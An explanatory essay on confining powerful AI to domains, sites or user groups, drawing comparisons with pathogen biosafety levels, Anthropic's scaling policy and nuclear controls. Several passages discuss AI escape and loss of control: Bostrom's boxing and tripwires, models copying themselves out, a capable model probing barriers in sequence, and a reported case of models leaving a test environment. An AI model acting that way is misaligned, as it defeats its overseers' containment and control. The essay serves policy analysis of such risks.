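# Confining powerful AI to designated domains or sites as a safety strategy

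## What it means to confine AI to a domain or a site

Deployment zoning is a strategy for making powerful AI safer by allowing a system to operate only in named sectors, places, trials or groups of users. A government can impose these limits by law, and a company can adopt them for its own product. Governments have long handled other hazards similarly. They require laboratories to keep dangerous pathogens in specially built rooms, control who may work with nuclear material, and sometimes let financial firms try a new product on a few customers before selling it to everyone.

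The strategy takes three basic forms. A domain restriction limits what people may use a system for. A hospital, for example, might have permission to use an AI system only to diagnose disease. A site restriction limits where a system may run or be stored. A law could, for instance, allow the most capable models only in licensed and monitored data centres. An access restriction limits who may use a system. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to approved organisations.

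A time-limited trial combines all of these. Many such trials take place in a regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm test a new product for a fixed period under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. For example, a health regulator might let two hospitals use an AI system for one year to read the chest X-rays of consenting patients. This permission limits the system's purpose, sites, patients and period of use. When the year ends, the regulator must decide whether to stop, extend or enlarge the trial, whereas a permanent restriction can continue without review.

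A domain restriction can limit how people are allowed to use a system or what the system is able to do, and the two provide very different protection. A general chatbot sold only for medical use can still write a fraudulent email if a user gets past its filters, but AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, cannot write one whatever its licence permits. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction in *Option control*. He traces an AI agent's options to both its environment and its capabilities, so one can limit what the agent is able to reach or what it is able to do once there.

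### What a boundary can buy

The most obvious benefit of confinement is that fewer people are exposed when something goes wrong. A faulty diagnostic system used in only two hospitals harms only their patients. Confinement can also give people time to prepare. If the owners of important software get a flaw-finding model some months before criminals have anything like it, they can repair the flaws first. Confinement can also produce evidence about a system. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that people who deploy a system in a limited domain they know well should be able to monitor it, notice harmful effects early, and step in. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that early action matters because a system is exceedingly difficult to roll back once it is in use, especially once others have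 the same capability.

These benefits do not last equally long. Exposure stays lower only while the boundary is in place. The usefulness of the extra time depends on what defenders do with it. The evidence remains available after the boundary ends, but it can mislead because it comes from selected users in favourable conditions. For example, a trial among vetted users provides little evidence about misuse, because vetting has already removed the people most likely to misuse the system.

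### Which dangers it addresses

AI can cause harm in several ways, which risk assessors usually treat separately. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) distinguishes significant help to someone who wants to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack from loss of control, where a model undermines its operators' ability to direct it or shut it down. Accidents, in which a system makes a bad mistake, and theft of the model itself are further risks.

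Suppose the developer of a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks offers it only to the security teams of banks and hospitals. Vetting customers reduces misuse, since a criminal cannot just open an account. It does little to prevent accidents, because a vetted team can still crash a hospital's network by mistake. It also helps only slightly against theft. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are enough to run a copy. These sit on the developer's servers, so their safety depends on the security of that site. If the model itself starts to act against its operators' intentions, the danger depends much more on which networks it can reach from where it runs than on who its customers are.

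Under a site restriction, guards and isolated networks make it harder for people to steal a model and for the model to copy itself to other machines. But a model in a well-guarded data centre can still serve millions of people over the internet, any of whom may misuse it.

Restricting an AI to a narrow domain gives little protection if the domain itself is dangerous. Aguirre would generally put specialised systems under lighter rules, but he thinks an expert virology system should probably face stricter ones, even if it is narrow and only answers questions. Mateusz extends this concern to any domain where the abilities needed to do great good are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and calls such domains "high-risk". Self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy all qualify, so a domain restriction protects least in many of the domains where people most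 want powerful AI.

### Who proposes confinement, and why

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known theoretical treatment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He worries about a machine far more capable than people, with goals that its makers did not intend. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, sets out two kinds of remedy. Motivation selection shapes the machine's goals, while capability control limits what it can do. Bostrom describes several forms of capability control. "Boxing" minimises contact between the machine and the outside world. "Stunting" limits its abilities or its information. "Tripwires" are hidden tests that shut it down if it breaches a set limit, and incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Boxing resembles a strict site restriction, and stunting can amount to a domain restriction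 built into the machine.

Bostrom points out that a boxed machine is useless without some contact with the world, and that small channels are hard to close. He also warns that a machine stunted enough to be safe may no longer be worth having, while a more capable one may infer a great deal from the little information it gets. According to legal scholar John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom thinks the limits must be in place before a machine becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

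The reading guide adds an objection to every form of confinement. Boxing and stunting seem only to delay a dangerous machine, and meanwhile someone less careful may build an unconstrained one that overtakes it. On that view, capability control is much like slowing down research, because it helps in the short term while people look for something better. The guide also notes that this may be too pessimistic, since a confined system might still do enough useful work to help bring about a more stable situation.

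Aguirre has a similar fear but draws a different boundary. He thinks the worst danger comes from combining three traits: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He argues that systems strong in all three should not exist until their makers can show that the systems are controllable. He calls everything short of that "Tool AI" and would let it flourish. Examples include an auction bidding program, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go and is highly capable but narrow.

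Aguirre relies mostly on law. Developers of systems with all three traits would face strict liability, under which they answer for harm even if nobody proves them at fault, and would need licences with stricter requirements for more capable systems. A developer who shows that a system is weak, narrow or passive would escape the harshest liability. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under roughly the rules it has now. Aguirre also wants hard caps on computing power, initially 10^27 arithmetic operations in total for any model's output and 10^20 per second while it runs, though he concedes that more efficient methods may in time require lower caps. His scheme mainly restricts the kinds of system people may build, and only secondarily where they use them.

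Aguirre believes people would lose surprisingly little by confining AI in this way. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, the large general model that OpenAI released in 2023. He accepts that delaying some cures would be a real loss, but argues that humanity can build the stronger systems once it knows how to do so safely, whereas it may not be able to undo a mistake. The argument is good for humanity as a whole but much weaker for any single company or country, because a rival may go ahead while it waits. Aguirre acknowledges this, and for the most dangerous systems he wants an agreement that includes at least the United States and China.

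A more technical doubt is whether the three traits can be separated at all. The phrase "Tool AI" comes from a 2012 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who imagined software that works out the best action and displays it, as a map program does, but leaves a person to act. Mateusz summarises the objections that followed. Systems that act by themselves are often more useful, so their owners have reason to bend the rules; the definition is vague enough that people could follow its wording while defeating its purpose; and acting independently may help a sufficiently capable system achieve whatever goal it has. Aguirre admits in a footnote that greatly increasing any one of his traits tends to raise the others.

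Mateusz counters with the uneven abilities of the language models of early 2025, one of which could answer doctoral-level science questions but played noughts and crosses badly. This is weak support for a long-term strategy, because developers are working to close such gaps and Mateusz grants that nobody knows how long they will last. AlphaFold is better evidence because its makers built it to be narrow, though that also limits it to predicting molecular structures.

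The most prominent proposal from inside the industry came from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. His main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of a set of hard cases from a medical journal, while he says doctors solve about 20% at most. Suleyman expects a series of such specialised systems to be easier to align and contain than a single unlimited one. However, MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", software that coordinates other AI models, so its medical focus does not guarantee that those models are also specialised.

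His idea of a domain is also loose. Next to medicine and clean energy, he lists an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. That seems to cover most of ordinary life.

Commercial circumstances help to explain the proposal. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) presented it as part of an effort to catch up in a crowded race, following a new deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) called the "humanist" label a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. These circumstances don't make the argument wrong, and Suleyman openly acknowledges its weak point, that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. In September 2026 his division published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models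 as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) describes the code as centred on control of the model and human primacy, with a clear chain of command. In the same interview Suleyman called on AI companies to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. A general-purpose system could satisfy both the code and this call for disclosure without staying in any one domain.

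Yao Xie, a doctoral researcher at University College Dublin, uses the word "zoning" in a different sense. Her two-page outline, *AI Contextual Framework* (Xie, 2025), sorts human activities into three groups, with the aim of protecting human dignity and well-being as society becomes more automated. In adaptation zones, such as predicting when machinery needs maintenance or managing supply chains, AI may operate broadly. In non-adaptation zones, such as psychotherapy and palliative care, it must not replace human judgement. In hybrid zones, such as medical diagnosis and the marking of students' work, AI may assist a person but not take over the decision. The outline does not specify which bodies would draw the zones, by what legal means, or how to settle disputes over where an activity belongs.

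Xie, Suleyman, Bostrom and Aguirre would therefore disagree about particular cases. Xie would permit wide automation of supply chains because little human contact is at stake there, but a highly capable and autonomous system running the world's logistics is the sort of thing that worries Bostrom and Aguirre. An AI companion that offers emotional support fits easily within Suleyman's plan but comes very close to what Xie would forbid. A small chatbot acting as a therapist would trouble Xie but hardly concern Bostrom. A boundary drawn for one of these purposes may not serve another, so anyone who claims that confinement "works" needs to specify which harm it prevents.

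### How a boundary stops protecting

A boundary can stop protecting in three ways. The first is a leak, in which the confined AI, or use of it, gets outside without permission. A thief may copy a model's weights, an approved customer may share a password, or the system may itself find a way onto an outside network. Aguirre expects strong temptations to steal models, since one that was expensive to build is valuable to whoever takes it.

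Widening happens when those in charge decide to enlarge or remove the boundary. It is not necessarily a failure, since a trial that goes well ought to lead to wider use, but evidence should drive the decision rather than money or rivalry. Aguirre warns of "enormous pressure to use or deploy" a costly system once it exists. A company can also widen the boundary without announcing it, by stretching a vague category until it covers most of what customers want.

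Substitution occurs when someone outside the boundary builds or obtains an equivalent of the confined system. Guarding the original, however well, then no longer protects anyone. This happens quickly once an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, matches the confined system. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can involve both a leak and substitution. An outsider may need unauthorised access to collect the outputs, but the new model is what makes the boundary useless. Bans in a single country are also open to substitution because, as Aguirre notes, developers can generally get around them by moving.

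The remedies have little in common. Better security reduces leaks but does nothing about a rival's equivalent model. An independent regulator may resist widening the boundary too early, but it has no power over a laboratory abroad. Judging a particular boundary requires knowing which of these events ended its protection, how soon, and what people did in the meantime.

A system can also cause harm while staying within its boundary. Mateusz's definition of "bounded AI" therefore requires a system's large effects to stay within a chosen domain and to obey further limits inside it. An AI laboratory assistant that works only on drug discovery could still produce a drug with disastrous effects, and a system that only performs surgery could still kill the patient. Mateusz wants a trustworthy outside party to assess each of the assistant's experiments beforehand, and wants the surgical system to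 defer to a human surgeon when uncertainty is high and the possible damage is great.

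## Laboratories for dangerous pathogens

Microbiologists have confined dangerous pathogens to particular rooms for decades. Their standard reference in the United States is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health published in 2020. It describes four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, each a set of practices, equipment and building features. These levels restrict where work can be done, and the level required depends on the task as well as the pathogen.

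### From a pathogen to a level

A laboratory chooses its biosafety level through a six-step risk assessment. One pathogen that requires such an assessment is the virus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003.

Staff begin with the hazards of the agent. Berkeley Lab, a US government research centre, tells its scientists to consider how harmful the agent is, who is susceptible to it, and how it could reach them. The hazards of SARS point to BSL-3. It killed about one in ten of the people known to have caught it, it spreads through the air at close range, few people are immune, and there is no licensed vaccine.

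The next step is to assess the procedures. Growing SARS virus multiplies it, and spinning or pipetting the culture can throw fine droplets into the air. A routine test on a patient's blood involves far less virus and little spray. The third step is to choose the biosafety level and any extra precautions. A laboratory would therefore normally grow the virus at BSL-3 but could run the blood test at BSL-2.

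The remaining steps check that decision. In its guidance on the manual, Stony Brook University strongly recommends a review by a biosafety professional, an expert on the agent and the institution's biosafety committee, and warns that funders or regulators may require one. The head of the laboratory then makes sure that staff have the necessary skills and that the equipment works, and regularly revisits the whole assessment. If too little is known about an agent, the University of Illinois says in its guidance that it is prudent to consider additional safeguards until more data are available.

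Choosing a biosafety level for a pathogen takes judgement. Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) is meant for agents that spread through the air, often kill, and lack a vaccine or treatment. The SARS virus meets part of that description, and one of the laboratories that later had an accident with it was working at BSL-4.

### What each level adds

ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), written by a committee of the biosafety profession's association, describes each biosafety level (BSL). BSL-1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Staff can work at an open bench as long as they wash their hands and keep food out of the room. BSL-2 is for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*. The laboratory restricts entry, trains staff on the particular agent, and moves any procedure that might splash or spray into a biological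 safety cabinet, a ventilated workbench that draws air away from the worker and through a filter.

BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Staff do all open handling inside a cabinet, and containment depends much more on the building than at lower levels. ABSA International lists two self-closing doors at the entrance, air that flows inward from the corridor, and an autoclave, which sterilises waste with pressurised steam. At BSL-4, the level for Ebola virus, staff either reach the agent through gloves fixed into a sealed cabinet or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. They shower on the way out, and the facility filters the exhaust air and sterilises the waste water.

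Biosafety specialists call the cabinets and protective clothing primary barriers, because they separate the worker from the pathogen. The building is the secondary barrier, which protects everyone outside the laboratory. Staff must also work carefully throughout. The barriers multiply one another's effect only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Three such barriers that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million. But a single mistake can defeat them all, as when a technician wrongly believes that a sample is dead and carries it past the cabinet, the airlock and the filters.

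### What has escaped

The fullest published record is *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, a 2023 review in *The Lancet Microbe* by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues. They searched the medical literature and three biosafety databases for reports in English, Chinese and German. In 94 usable reports, they counted 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died. Separately, they found 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped containment, including 12 in which it got outside the laboratory.

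Most of the infections came from the lower levels. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounted for 154 of the 309. Of those, 109 belonged to one American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones, which also sickened children who lived with them. Only three infections involved pathogens in the highest of the four risk groups that governments use to rank microbes. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the rules are stricter, but also because far fewer people handle such pathogens. The two effects can't be separated without knowing how many people worked at each level.

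About 69% of the infections resulted from procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. Needlestick injuries and spills caused about 7% each. Several of the escapes also resulted from ordinary mistakes. A US Army site mailed live anthrax because staff had not fully killed it. In 2014, people clearing a cold store on the NIH campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, which only two laboratories may hold under international agreement. Nobody fell ill in either case. The worst escape of the period came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, where the use of expired disinfectant in 2019 led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease.

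These totals are certainly too low, since few countries require reporting, as Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes in discussing the same review. The United States accounted for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects fuller reporting more than greater carelessness. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by some of the same researchers (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections in 250 reports. Three more years can hardly account for more than twice as many infections, so the count depends heavily on how researchers search. The figures are good evidence of how containment fails, but not a reliable measure of how often it does.

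SARS escaped from laboratories three times within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic, and Blacksell and colleagues attributed all three escapes to procedural error. In Singapore in August 2003, a student caught it from a West Nile virus sample that he did not know was contaminated. In December, a scientist at a military institute in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up spilled waste in a BSL-4 laboratory without proper protection, and then flew to a conference. Neither infected anyone else, though the authorities traced 84 people who might have been exposed in the first case and 74 in the second.

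A worse escape happened in Beijing in April 2004, when researchers at the national virology institute took virus they believed to be inactivated out of the high-containment area and used it in an ordinary laboratory. Eleven people caught SARS, and one of them, a researcher's mother, died. The cabinets and airlocks still worked, but staff had carried the virus past them.

Public health workers stopped the spread by isolating the patients, tracing 747 contacts in the Beijing case, and quarantining many of them. This worked largely because people with SARS are most infectious some days after they become visibly ill, so doctors can usually find them in time. An infection that spread before symptoms appeared would have been much harder to contain.

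In the summer of 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped from a site at Pirbright, in southern England. A government animal-health institute and a commercial vaccine maker shared the site, and both worked with the virus. Contaminated wastewater leaked from old, damaged drains, lorries working on the site probably carried infected soil onto the road, and cattle on a nearby farm caught the disease. Officials banned the movement of livestock across Great Britain and slaughtered the herds on infected farms. They lifted the restrictions in early September, but found another infected farm within days and imposed them again. The outbreak affected eight premises.

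In both cases, a second line of defence outside the laboratory contained the pathogen. This worked because sick people and cattle can be noticed and kept in one place.

### More laboratories and uneven oversight

Such accidents could now happen in more places. The Global BioLabs project at King's College London counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation in 2023, about twice as many as a decade earlier, with 18 more planned or under construction. New laboratories help countries diagnose outbreaks quickly, and a modern building may well be safer than an old one. But every new site needs trained staff and maintenance for decades, and the drains at Pirbright fell into disrepair when money for upkeep ran short.

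Who enforces the boundary depends on who funds the laboratory and which microbes it handles. The CDC manual is only advisory, although some people use it as regulation, against its editors' stated intent. NIH attaches binding rules on genetic engineering to its grants. Federal law also requires any laboratory, public or private, to register before it handles "select agents", which are especially dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the SARS virus and Ebola. A private company that takes no federal money and works only with microbes that are not select agents must obey general workplace-safety and waste laws, but no federal agency has to approve its biosafety arrangements.

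A case in Reedley, California, showed how wide the gap in oversight can be. In late 2022 a city inspector noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The building held an unlicensed private laboratory, with vials labeled as HIV, malaria and other infectious agents, and about a thousand mice. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a strategy for dangerous biological research that receives no federal funding, and to propose legislation wherever they lacked the authority to act. The order cannot itself grant that authority, which must come from Congress.

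### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for the company's own models, "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). The policy distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, because someone might steal the model or it might escape by itself. Each level therefore had two sets of requirements, one for deploying the model and one for storing its weights.

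ASL-1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and required no precautions. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covered models that might offer information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be of practical help. ASL-2 required security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, and a published acceptable use policy.

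ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without help. Anthropic promised to guard the weights of such a model well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only if expert testers who tried hard to misuse it found no risk of catastrophe. It also promised to pause if its models became more capable faster than its safety measures improved. It did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

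Anthropic has since removed much of this structure. In October 2024 it stopped using the levels to classify models and kept them as names for groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards and stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

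Then, in February 2026, the company rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the risk was hard to measure. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, it called the political climate "anti-regulatory", saying that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and now prioritised competitiveness and economic growth. Third, a company might find the higher levels impossible to meet alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

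By the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used ASLs only to describe protections already in place. For more capable future models, the company had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and preferred to ask what argument a developer should have to make about its systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes such an argument through a chain of claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and assesses each one. This approach can suit a particular model better than a checklist. But an outsider will find it harder to verify than whether a laboratory has two doors, because two experts can read the same safety argument and disagree about whether it succeeds.

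In 2023 Anthropic wrote that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. By 2026 it had reversed its position, arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and so it would no longer bind itself to the strictest measures alone. This problem of substitution is real, but every company in a race can make the same argument at any time. If a commitment lapses whenever competitors are careless, it lapses in the very conditions that made people want it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, narrowly sided with the company. It argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will keep, though the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how its rivals reacted.

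Anthropic says that while the levels lasted, they forced it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that ASL-3 proved feasible at reasonable cost. According to GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US regulators it had crossed its policy's threshold for AI doubling the speed of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Under the July policy, crossing this threshold brings more security research, fuller records of AI development and outside review, but does not automatically stop a release. Anthropic has to delay only in certain circumstances, for instance if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. Even so, on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei,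 announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), and the company decides when that pause ends.

### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with biosafety levels is imperfect, as Anthropic noted in 2023, because the top biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. This difference matters less than it seems, because biologists also meet agents they don't understand, as they did with SARS in early 2003, and handle them at a higher level until they know more. Anthropic says it did much the same by applying ASL-3 when it could not rule the danger out. The larger difference is speed. SARS virus in a freezer doesn't change during two years of study, but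 in that time an AI model becomes obsolete and its successors can do things that the researchers never tested.

Money is a more serious problem. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory wants a live sample of SARS virus, so there is little pressure to let it out. A language model earns most of its value by serving millions of people, and a company that confined one to a secure site would lose its business. That is why the ASLs had a deployment half, which has no real counterpart in biosafety. The closest equivalent would be a laboratory that kept its virus locked up but let strangers direct experiments on it over the internet. Some evidence from biology suggests that commerce makes containment harder. Vaccine factories were responsible for only four of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found, but one of the four was Lanzhou, by far the largest. Factories grow pathogens in bulk and on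 a schedule, which one would expect to make escapes more likely, though a handful of cases can't prove that this was the cause.

Viruses and AI model weights can both be copied, but leaked weights would be harder to contain. Detection and quarantine, which ended the SARS and Pirbright outbreaks, would be mostly unavailable, because stolen weights cause no symptoms and a thief can send them around the world in an afternoon and keep a spare copy offline. Running a large model for many users does require powerful computers, which the authorities could look for, but these would be a much weaker sign of a leak than a hospital full of patients. To be equally safe, an AI laboratory would need a better record of preventing leaks than a pathogen laboratory, because it would have fewer chances to contain one.

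A virus also doesn't try to escape. Nearly all recorded escapes began with human error or worn-out equipment, and engineers can guard against those by adding barriers that are unlikely to fail together. A capable AI model may search for the weak point in each barrier and exploit them in sequence, so the one-in-a-million calculation no longer applies. In July 2026, OpenAI models did get out of a test environment. A company that confines such a model has to plan, as a prison does, for the possibility that it may be trying to get out, and biosafety manuals contain little guidance on that.

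The procedures of these laboratories apply to AI better than their physical barriers do. A biosafety committee reviews the work before it starts and can include people with no stake in the result. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its own safety levels, judged its own compliance and revised the levels when they became difficult, though it now submits some of its risk reports to outside reviewers. It has at times been candid about lapses. Its policy page still lists that one round of tests in 2024 was three days late and that others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022) describes the new weight that the sixth edition of the US biosafety manual gives to reporting accidents and exposures. Biologists learned most of what they know about containment from such reports,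 though many reports are still missing.

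## Nuclear plants and export-controlled facilities

Many governments have wanted nuclear technology, unlike live pathogens, so its guards have had to worry far more about theft and about rivals building their own. Export controls extend the same effort to other technology with military uses, including AI chips.

### A monopoly on dangerous work

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government wanted a plan to stop others from building them. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible. Most of its ideas came from a five-member board under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, with Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board followed Oppenheimer in recommending an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly on most of the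 important nuclear work.

A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs, so if countries may own reactors for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to work out what each owner intends to do with the plutonium. The board concluded that no inspection system could do this reliably, and that rivalry would tempt countries to cheat. It therefore proposed to take away their legal right to do such work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as published by Atomic Archive, gives the example of mining. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The board called such a mine a "red light". Inspectors would still have to find it, but they would not have to judge anyone's intentions.

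A monopoly on everything nuclear would have been burdensome, so the board tried to limit its scope. In a later chapter, also on Atomic Archive, the board classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning either into a weapon. The Authority would therefore have controlled uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives.

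The board considered an activity safe if it could not physically contribute to a bomb, even with little supervision. Hospitals could use radioactive tracers, and universities could run small research reactors. The board also allowed large power reactors, with some hesitation, if their fuel was "denatured", meaning mixed with material that made it unsuitable for explosives. It estimated that a country that seized the fuel from such a reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it, which would give the rest of the world that long to respond.

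The board warned that the line it had drawn between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", because someone might learn to make bombs from denatured fuel or find a replacement for the enormous enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It wanted the authority to do advanced research itself, because an authority that only policed others would soon know too little to notice such changes.

The worries that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in bombs and that enrichment plants could be hidden both proved reasonable. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with such plutonium, which many people had thought unsuitable. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) recounts how American officials realised around 1960 that a determined country could build a gas-centrifuge plant in secret. Recent proposals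 for treaties that would allow advanced AI only at monitored computing sites also face the problem of detection, since better methods could let people do the same work with fewer computers, which would be harder to find.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to present the scheme to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block them. Los Alamos National Laboratory considers the loss of the veto his most important change. The United States offered to eliminate its own bombs, but only once the Authority could prevent anyone else from building one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

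Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb first and discuss enforcement afterwards. The United States would not give up its weapons without controls, because it was sending its soldiers home while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's plan that December, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

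Baruch's penalties made agreement harder but probably were not decisive. The Department of Energy's history quotes a Soviet diplomat who privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union was already working urgently on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The scheme could have protected people only if every country able to do the dangerous work had joined, and the Soviet Union had more to gain by catching up than by joining.

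### How centrifuge designs left the Netherlands

In the 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran URENCO, a smaller international enrichment project. It used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the uranium-235. The three governments kept the designs secret, partly because the United States feared a foreigner might get hold of them and had pressed for secrecy. The treaty that set up URENCO required all three governments to agree before an outsider could see sensitive information.

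Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch contractor to the project in 1972. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021) analyzes a British government file that gives two accounts of how he got past that rule. In one, Khan had clearance only for "restricted" documents but received secret ones through a misunderstanding. In the other, he had clearance for secret work, but a security officer failed to tell the joint commission that had to approve foreigners. The officer's superiors later forced him to retire.

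Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, and his employer let him take documents home to work on with his wife. He also visited the production area, where staff saw him with a writing pad, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings. Plant officials had him moved after catching him with secret papers nobody had assigned to him, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. He left for Pakistan in late 1975 but kept asking former colleagues for information. He could also travel back to the Netherlands, because the authorities did not grasp how serious the breach was until 1979.

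Parts of the story are disputed. The official Dutch inquiry could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data, though it found it plausible that Pakistan had benefited from his work. The history site Kernenergie in Nederland calls the published version of that inquiry heavily sanitised. In an interview reported in Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. If so, the authorities knew about the leak and chose to monitor it rather than stop it. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because of procedural mistakes.

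Even with the designs, Pakistan had to buy electrical inverters, 6,200 steel tubes and many other parts abroad to build a bomb. This gave Western governments further chances to stop it, most of which they missed. Centrifuges based on URENCO designs later turned up in Iran and in Libya, which had ordered parts for 10,000 of a more advanced type, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has less to buy, because they need only the computers to run it.

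Security clearances were meant to establish whether a person would keep secrets, not to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Export law deals with that separately, based on which country would gain the technology. In the British file, officials also seem to have confused the two, because they assumed that anyone with a clearance could safely see centrifuge designs.

### Exporting to someone in the same room

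The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Whether a company needs a licence to export something on the list depends on the item, its destination and who will use it. BIS applies the same test when a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner in the United States, because the deemed-export rule treats this as an export to that person's country. The rule, in *§ 734.13 Export*, does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, sharing can include having a conversation or letting someone inspect a machine closely enough to learn how it works.

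Suppose an Ohio company makes precision sensors and would need a licence to send the designs to Brazil. It wants to hire a Brazilian engineer who has a US work visa. It can hire her, since BIS does not regulate employment, but it can't show her the designs without a licence. The rule would not apply if she had a green card or had come as a refugee. If she were a Brazilian citizen with permanent residency in Britain, the company would check the rules for Britain instead.

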